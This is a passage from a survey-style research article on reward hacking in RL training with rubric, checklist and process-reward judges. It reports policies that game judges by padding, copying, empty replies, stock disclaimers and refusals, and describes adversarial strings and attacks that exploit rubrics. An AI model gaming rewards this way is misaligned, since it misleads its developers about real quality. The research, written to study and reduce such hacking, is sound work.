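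One reason may be that a criterion's influence depends on more than its stated weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as its average score on answers that meet it minus its average score on answers that don't. Suppose the judge's scores clearly separate correct from incorrect second hands, averaging 0.98 and 0.02, but barely separate correct from incorrect minute hands, averaging 0.60 and 0.40. With three equally weighted criteria, a correct second hand adds 0.32 to the average reward and a correct minute hand only 0.07. The criterion that is hardest to judge therefore has the least influence, though it may well be the most important.

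Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the results worse, even with true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 74.6 to 71.7 percent, partly because stretching a vague criterion's scores also stretches their noise. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 lowered the share to 31.4 percent because it produced many ties. They had more success when they limited how far any one criterion could separate two answers, using the typical low and high scores in the current group as bounds.

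Fan and colleagues consider a ranking correct if answers that meet more criteria rank higher. Their method makes the reward more accurately reflect the number of criteria met, which is useful if that number is what the developer wants to reward. It would not stop a policy from meeting the easy criteria and missing the important one.

### Sums and minimums over reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole, so its scores also have to be combined. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared two rules for doing this when training on mathematics problems. The usual rule credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards. The paper's own rule bases the credit on the lowest score and gives nothing to steps after the worst one.

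To implement this, they multiply each step's score rᵢ by

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and add up the results. The parameter T sets how strict the rule is. When T is very large, the total approaches the average of the scores, and as T approaches 0, it approaches the minimum. The false clock would get 0.67 at the first extreme, 0.33 at T = 0.5 and 0.10 at T = 0.1, the value they used in training.

With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. The policy scored well on introductory steps, in which it talked about the problem, but risked low scores when it attempted a solution, so it learned to write only introductions. By step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and accuracy reached 49.3 percent, slightly better than the 48.3 percent from rewarding correct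 final answers.

Taking the minimum only delayed the hacking. At training step 270, correctness fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had started to write replies like "Thank you." or nothing at all, and the reward model gave these high scores. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised accuracy to 53.3 percent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that hacking is inevitable if the step scores are the only reward.

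Both failures follow from the policy's control over the number of steps. A sum of positive scores grows with every harmless step, whereas a minimum can only fall, so the safest solution under the minimum is a very short one. Averages have a loophole too. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested the reward

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict).

A wrong solution with two good steps out of four earns 0.2. Padding it with 16 trivial but correct steps raises the reward to 0.36. Training did lead to this padding, while other rewards built on step scores led to single-step solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also warns that wordy, empty steps can easily exploit step-level rewards. Rahman and colleagues got their best results by using only the final verdict of a judge that had first gone through the steps.

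Newer attacks suggest that the choice of rule can make a model harder to exploit. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that raise the reward of flawed solutions. The reward rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on a model that uses the last step's score, and fell from 0.66 to 0.44 on one that uses the minimum, apparently because tokens that raised one step's score lowered another's. But the models differ in more than the rule, and on a larger version of the first model, which also uses the last step, the reward rose only from 0.29 to 0.35.

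Reinforcement learning succeeded where the token search had failed: policies trained on the step scores alone reached rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 percent. The model that uses the minimum step score encouraged policies to avoid errors by writing almost nothing, much like the "Thank you." replies. A rubric makes this harder because the developer fixes the number of criteria, but Zhao and colleagues found that some judges accept even empty answers.

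## Training against a list of criteria

Most of the experiments so far test only one of the four premises. Training a policy on a decomposed reward tests all four together. It can show whether the policy ends up better than one trained on a single rating, and whether the reward keeps rising after the answers stop improving. But the studies that compare lists with single ratings mostly report benchmark scores rather than hacking, and the main studies of hacking don't include a policy trained on a single rating for comparison.

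### Rubrics against single ratings

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7.5 criteria on average, labelling each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and the team tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward.

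With explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes/no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these verdicts. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and an avoided pitfall 0.9. With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, labels included, and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. The single-score baseline uses the same scale but no rubric.

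Implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads a list of criteria but no formula combines separate verdicts, did best. It beat the single rating by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Explicit aggregation also improved on the untrained model, but Gunjal and colleagues found its fixed weights brittle. These results fit the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where a judge that weighed the whole list itself did less damage than a weighted sum.

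A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. It helps separate the effect of the list from the effect of the information in it. All the rubric runs used implicit aggregation.

| Reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Single rating | 23.9 |
| Single rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0 |
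| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric raised the result by 7.8 points, so much of the 12-point gain from the best rubric probably comes from the information it contains. But a rubric written from the reference answer still beat a single rating made with that answer by 4.2 points. In another run on slightly more prompts, GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers, and the policy scored 32.7 percent. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so the rubrics could hardly have contained anything the judge didn't know. Writing the criteria down before scoring seems to help by itself, at least on a benchmark that also scores answers with rubrics.

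None of these results measures reward hacking directly. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so a habit that earned undeserved reward in training would have raised the HealthBench score too. The GPQA-Diamond result is less exposed to this problem because the questions have known answers, but that gain was much smaller.

### The same judge with and without a checklist

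Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a closer comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. For each of 130,000 real user instructions, their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used answers of varying quality to write a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, with a weight for each item. It then scored two new answers per instruction on every item, from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. If a short program could check an item, they included the program's result in the average.

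The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred answer in each pair. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. In the single-rating run, the same judge rated each whole answer 25 times from 0 to 100, using a nearly identical prompt without the checklist.

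| Benchmark | Before training | Single rating | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format instructions) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Training on single ratings left the policy below its starting score on all five benchmarks, while training on checklists raised all five scores. This is the best evidence that splitting a judgement improves training, because both runs used the same judge, instructions and training method. The checklist run also had the advantage of the programs, but it still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them. The quality of the list mattered too, as the FollowBench score was 72.8 when the model wrote checklists from the instruction alone.

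One example suggests why the single rating did so badly. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the single rating was 100 for both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. The same judge, when asked about the checklist items, gave the correct translation 95 and the fragments 0. A program, like the single rating, gave both answers 100.

The checklist scores were less accurate than those of Skywork, a specialised reward model. On RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, the checklist was right on 80.7 percent of the hard chat questions and 71.4 percent of the safety questions, compared with 89.9 and 93.0 percent for Skywork. Yet training on Skywork's scores lowered the FollowBench result to 69.5. It raised AlpacaEval to 44.8, compared with 36.2 for the checklist, so the checklist was a more consistent reward but not always a better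 one.

Viswanathan and colleagues ran into reward hacking in early experiments, when the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and suit the context. They don't report how often the policy did this before or after the change. Their set-up also limited how much hacking could occur, because they sampled all the answers before training began. The policy could learn loopholes that appeared in the sample, but it couldn't try new ones against the judge.

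Other positive results have the same gap. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on rubrics drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The trained model earned 71.7 percent of the possible reward on new rubrics and improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

### New passes that a stronger panel rejects

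Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured hacking directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not count toward the reward. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria, and most of its errors were false positives. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 percent in both fields. All the judges used one-call grading.

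Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the policy had just started to pass and computed what share of them the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

The sums run over all criteria on 300 test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. Criteria on which the panel disagrees don't count as exploited, which keeps the estimate conservative.

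| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's new credit was undeserved. A larger policy didn't change this. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the undeserved share also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

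The rate could rise even if the policy were not learning to fool the judge. A judge that makes random mistakes will credit some unmet criteria at every checkpoint. Once the policy stops improving, it produces fewer genuine new passes, so these mistakes make up a larger share of the new passes. HealthBench is a useful check because physicians wrote its rubrics and a different model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. The table gives the two medical runs' scores in percent.

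| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the training reward kept rising. Under the strong judge, it rose until step 350 and then stayed roughly level. So the policy got worse under the weak judge, but by this measure it stayed well above its starting point. This also makes the HealthBench gains of Gunjal and colleagues more believable, since training against GPT-4o-mini evidently produces some real improvement before doing harm.

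Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, again using one-call grading, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's benchmark answers every 20 steps. On the hard part of HealthBench, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from a peak of 67.5 percent to about 46 by step 600. Yang and colleagues note that a fixed difference in strictness between the two judges can't explain this, because it would move a curve up or down without changing its shape.

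The results for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues tested all the judges against medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge and each member of the panel scored about 80, so some of the 15 to 21 percent of new credits that the panel rejected may be cases where the strong judge was right. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower (76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science), yet it gave about seven times as many wrong credits during training as the strong judge. A developer who compared the two judges on ordinary answers would have badly underestimated that difference.

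### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why each error happened, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a dose and a duration, and the answer gives only the dose |
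| Implied content | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning about alcohol, and the answer only says to "take care" |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The criterion requires a specific cause of anaemia, and the answer discusses anaemia in general |

The most common error, passing a criterion with several conditions when only some were met, is a reason to split criteria further. Judges made this error even though the grading prompt told every judge to pass such a criterion only if all its conditions held. In about half of the errors of the second type, the answer made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualifier that the criterion also required. Together, these two groups make up a little over half of all the errors, and a finer list might have prevented many of them. It would probably help less when a judge accepts an answer that addresses the right topic without making the required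 claim.

The mix of errors was nearly the same for both training judges, in both fields and at every stage of training. A better judge made fewer mistakes of the same kinds, which fits the earlier evidence that judges from different companies make many of the same errors.

When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges grade each criterion in a separate call on the expert-labelled medical answers, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. This is some evidence against the concern that a judge is less careful when it has to return a dozen verdicts in one call. They didn't train a policy with separate-call grading, so it might still hold up better under optimisation. They also didn't train one on a single rating, so their experiment shows that a policy can hack a decomposed reward, but not that decomposition makes hacking worse.

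### A warning sign that needs no panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and computed how probable those answers were under the policy with and without the rubric in the prompt:

gap = (mean log-probability per token without the rubric) − (the same with the rubric).

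The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint in each run, so a developer watching only that curve would have had no reason to stop training early.

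The same measurements show how little the weaker training achieved. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 out of 1 when the rubric was in its prompt. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The model could already write answers that met most of the criteria, but hundreds of steps of reward for meeting them did not teach it to do so without seeing the list.

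### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Using a strong judge didn't fix the problems with what the rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained policy's answers on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when judging without it. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the answers had changed.

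| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were also nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. The rubrics are the likely cause. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was for safety disclaimers, which take one stock sentence.

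Rubrics come out this way because a writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer could be misleading or bloated. Even when models write criteria for such faults, the criteria may not help much. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the pitfall criteria left their HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 percent, and they suspect that models are poor at anticipating the mistakes that matter.

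The preference for the untrained policy may be somewhat exaggerated. The judges without a rubric were still instructed to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A judge with those instructions will mark down a policy that has learned to write at length. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's answers grew much less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and the policy's score on the physicians' rubrics rose by almost half. Whether the trained policy is worse therefore depends partly on how much a reader minds the extra length. But all three judges also reported a fall in factual correctness, which is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

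A stronger training judge still reduced the decline. In medicine, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points with a weak training judge and by 0.95 with a strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The same reversal appears in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, though not in every field. Two judges without a rubric compared the policy trained on a weighted sum with the untrained one. In medicine they preferred the untrained policy in 65.7 and 93.6 percent of pairs. In writing they preferred it in only 0 and 1.4 percent, so the training worked there. In science they disagreed, at 1.2 and 90.3 percent, which shows that such results can depend heavily on the choice of judge.

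Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the medical reversal to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, because regrouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. These explanations are compatible, since a sum adds points for every extra item in an answer and a list with few penalties subtracts almost none. Since most of the loss remained after regrouping, changing the formula alone is unlikely to be enough.

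They also appear to differ on when the damage starts. Both HealthBench curves under GPT-4o-mini rose for at least 200 steps before falling, and *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) puts the usual onset of rubric hacking in the last third of training. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its medical policies, tested them along the way, and found that appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A likely reason for the difference is that scores on a benchmark that rewards coverage keep rising as the policy learns to include more, which hides early damage to everything else. Some hacking does start late, though. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge, self-praise took more than 450 steps to take hold.

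### Training where the true reward is known

In all of these studies, another language model estimates true quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program can compute true quality exactly. The task uses access rules of the kind that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. They allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. The model being trained, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible.

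There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal reason for a decision, meaning a set of features that settles it and has none to spare. The true reward combines two quantities:

- Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason.
- Recall, R, is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever reason it covers best.

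The reward is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, recall is 1 and precision is 0.375. The reward before penalties is then 0.55, whereas a judge that measured only recall would give full marks.

Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged the judge in seven ways and trained the policy for 150 steps against each version, while the exact program scored every answer in the background. The true reward before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs. The noise row shows the middle of the three noise levels tested.

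| Judge used in training | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall only | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15 percent of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Cannot tell certain similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Works from a copy of the rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
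| Uses a language model to read which features the answer cites | 0.865 |

The policy hacked two of these judges, the one that checks only for sufficient features and the one that measures only recall, by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first sufficiency run, the judge's score on new requests reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run, whereas it fell from 5.3 to 3.9 under the exact reward.

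A judge that measures only recall is much like a rubric that lists only what an answer should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues could show only that presence criteria, length and false claims rose together. Here the researchers deliberately removed the penalty for irrelevant material, and padding followed. The task is far simpler than medical advice, but the result supports the same explanation with an intervention.

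The judge that checked only the stated decision failed for a different reason. The policy already got the decision right, so every answer in a group earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random misreading weakened the training signal but gave the policy nothing to exploit. Judges that confused features or lacked a rule did little harm because they still ranked most explanations correctly.

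The run with a language model is encouraging for decomposed verification. The model only identified which features an explanation cited, and a formula with a penalty for padding handled the rest of the scoring. The final true reward, 0.865, matched the average of the two exact runs. However, this was a single run, and identifying cited features is easier than answering the questions in most rubrics.

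Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each judge's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They found that the loss of true reward, compared with training on the exact reward, roughly followed

loss ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards differ at all. The factor β was 1.81 for judges that tend to score too high and 0.77 for judges that tend to score too low. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, that is a loss of 0.22 for a lenient judge and 0.09 for a strict one.

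Those constants should not be carried over to other systems. When the researchers repeated the work with different software, hardware and models, the sufficiency judge did harm in all ten runs, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. They tested several possible reasons for the difference, but none explained it. Lenient judges again did more damage than strict ones for the same selection error, although how much more was very uncertain.

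Measuring selection error before training takes little compute and doesn't require a policy, but it does require pairs of answers whose true order is known. In this case, a program supplied the pairs. For medical advice or essays, people would have to rank them, and would also have to think to include padded answers before any policy had produced them.

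## What the list leaves out, and attempts to repair it

The coverage premise is that any output meeting every criterion is what the developer wanted. No list of practical length names everything that matters in an essay or a medical answer, so most lists violate the premise to some degree. An omission does the most harm when the missing quality competes with the listed ones for a limited resource, such as space in the answer.

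### Why optimisation squeezes what the reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this competition. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each of them, but a shared constraint limits how much of them can exist at once. An optimiser receives a proxy reward that rises with only some of the attributes. If the process settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and earn more reward.

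Suppose a medical answer can have at most 300 words, which the policy divides between the diagnosis, the treatment and the exceptions. Suppose also that the answer's quality is √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the number of words on each part, in that order, so each part has diminishing returns. The rubric omits the exceptions, so the proxy reward is √x₁ + √x₂.

| Words on diagnosis, treatment, exceptions | Proxy reward | True quality |
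|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 130, 130, 40 | 22.8 | 29.1 |
| 150, 150, 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The exceptions disappear, but the loss is limited because a policy can't spend fewer than zero words on them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions for the loss to be unlimited. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimisation then eventually drives utility below any given level.

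The reader's time can be such an attribute if answers have no length limit. Suppose an answer of x words provides information worth 20√x but takes up reader's time worth x, so its true quality is 20√x − x. True quality peaks at 100 for an answer of 100 words, falls to 0 at 400 words, and is −300 at 900. A reward for information alone keeps rising with length. A length limit would bound the loss, but it wouldn't make the policy use its words well.

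The theorem assumes that more of a listed attribute always earns more reward. A yes/no criterion adds no more reward once the answer meets it, so a policy that had met the whole list would gain nothing more by cutting anything else. In practice, policies rarely meet the whole list. Even with a strong judge, the medical policy of Mahmoud and colleagues missed more than half of the criteria for required content. The protection also disappears if the reward is the judge's probability of "Yes", because that probability can always rise a little further.

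### Every claim true, and little said

Claim-by-claim factuality scores have a coverage gap. FActScore and similar methods split a text into claims, check each one against a source, and report the share that the source supports, regardless of whether the claims are informative or even different from each other. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect score by repeating ten times that Biden is human. Padding also hides errors. A biography with six true claims and four false ones scores 60 percent, and adding 30 trivial truths raises the score to 90 percent without correcting anything.

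Their remedy is a filter that selects claims before the check. It keeps a set in which no claim implies another, and it prefers claims that are hard to guess. The weight of a claim c is

weight = −log P(c | H),

where H is a set of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as that the person exists. A claim that follows from H has a probability near 1, so its weight is near 0.

When *DnDScore* (2024) applied the filter to ordinary model-written biographies, most FActScore results changed by no more than two percent. Repetition evidently mattered little in text that nobody had optimised, so developers testing on such text would have had little reason to worry about repetition.

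Training brings the problem out. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question from passages that a search has found. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support, according to a small checking model. A policy can raise this share by copying, since

reward = a + ρ(c − a),

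where ρ is the share of copied sentences, c is the share of copied sentences that the passages support, and a is the same share for sentences the policy writes itself. In one dataset with human labels, the passages failed to support 12.2 percent of written sentences but only 1.9 percent of copied ones. At those rates an answer with no copying would score 87.8 percent and a fully copied one 98.1 percent, even if the policy's own writing had become no more reliable.

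The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column measures matches with known correct answers. All figures except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
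| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, penalty for drifting from the original policy | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO produced very short answers, mostly copied. The penalty for copying reduced it, but the policy then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions and gave even fewer correct answers. Each penalty blocked only one way of getting a high reward.

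Another reason short answers gain from such a score is that they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. In a small test with GPT-5.1 as the judge, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that this fully explained why concise answers had seemed more faithful than long ones.

*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) checked policies that copy from their source against independent correct answers. Counting only answers that a policy stated itself, the trained policies averaged 21 percent accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, compared with 51 percent for the untrained ones. Across twelve retrained policies, the ones that copied more were less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). A judge that checks faithfulness without a reference answer would still rate the copied text highly, because it matches the source.

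Copying did damage when it replaced the answer. If a policy answered first and then copied, the copied text only added clutter after the answer. A formatting penalty, which developers commonly use against gaming, made copying worse. In a controlled test, the copying rate was 99 percent with the penalty and 27 percent when Nagori used only a cleaning step. The policies had trained on simple word-overlap measures that imitate what the judges look for, rather than on the judges themselves. The results show that the loophole exists and does damage, but not how quickly a policy trained against a real judge would find it.

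### Attacking rubrics on purpose

A factuality score omits the same things on every prompt, but when a language model writes a new rubric for each prompt, the omissions vary and someone has to look for them. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *ImpossibleRubrics*, using 169 tasks that ask for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support, which an honest answer has to admit. For each task, they prepared a certificate listing what an honest answer must and must not claim, and withheld it from the model that wrote the rubric.

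Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an attack, which was an answer designed to score well. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the attack and an honest answer. The rubric counted as exploited if the attack scored at least as high as the honest answer and Opus 5, acting as a checker, found that the attack violated the certificate.

One task required a single definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no prevention trials and contained no such number. A Claude Sonnet model wrote the rubric, which reserved 20 of its 100 points for the answer 0.0 percent, on the grounds that no trial existed. An answer of 0.0 percent scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36. The rubric's main fault was that it included a wrong criterion, not that it lacked one, and a judge that followed the rubric more closely would only have applied that criterion more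 reliably.

On the 150 tasks used for the main comparison, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8 percent for Opus 5 to 26 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it ranged from 36 to 98 percent. Rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so a good rubric was possible. Explicit instructions to guard against answers that exploit the rubric did not eliminate this difference.

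The rates are uncertain because they depend on how the checker is set up. Qin and colleagues tried three set-ups on the same 45 rubrics from one model, with the same attacks and scores, and the share of rubrics counted as exploited was 33.3, 75.6 and 66.7 percent. The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy in training usually can't do, though a policy makes up for this with many thousands of attempts.

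Rubrics that developers reuse across many prompts are also open to attack. In *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), an attacker takes one criterion at a time and writes a response that should score highly on it while defeating its purpose. A separate model, without access to the attack strategy or the score, decides whether the response is genuine. The fool rate is the share of attempts that get a high score and are judged to be exploits. The lowest fool rate for any source of rubrics was 30 percent, and different judges agreed more on rubrics from another source. Since each attack targets a single criterion, these rates don't measure the chance of fooling a whole rubric. They do show that a criterion the developer included may still not cover what it was meant to.

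Some gaps come from writing the whole list from one point of view. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, give the example of a user who asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written from a single role rewarded listing and describing every company, but not pointing out that the request is hardly feasible in one answer. They then had a model write criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist), and the combined list rewarded an answer that set a sensible scope.

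When GPT-OSS-120B wrote the criteria and judged, it picked the better answer in 74.5 percent of RewardBench-2 cases with five-role lists and 64.4 percent with single-role lists. The gains in training were smaller. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with rubrics from GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, scored 1.7 points higher on a general benchmark and 3.4 points higher on the hard part of HealthBench than it did with the best single-role reward. One model plays all five roles, though, so the list will still miss anything outside that model's knowledge.

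### Adding the missing check

The obvious repair is to add a criterion for whatever the developer knows is missing. The evidence for this and the other repairs comes from the people who proposed them.

Pham and colleagues replaced their reward with a credit for each sentence:

credit = (1 if not copied, else 0) × (1 if not empty, else 0) × support,

where support rises from 0 to 1 with the checker's confidence, once that confidence passes a threshold. They also changed GRPO to compare sentences with each other instead of comparing whole answers. Under ordinary GRPO, every sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely, including the copied ones.

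Across four models and five datasets, the new credit lowered the error rate of the policy's own sentences by a median of 38 percent, according to Gemma-4-31B, a judge not used in training. The policies also wrote 46 percent more supported sentences of their own, as measured by a second checker. Unlike a penalty for copying, the credit blocks several known ways to hack the reward at once, so a policy gains nothing by replacing copied sentences with empty ones. It doesn't protect against hacks that the researchers didn't foresee.

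In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found a gap shared by several image rewards. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately on a human-preference score, an object detector and a model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, and also on the first two together. Every version produced malformed or duplicated objects, such as bent tennis rackets and extra limbs. Combining two rewards helped only partly, because neither checked whether objects had a plausible structure.

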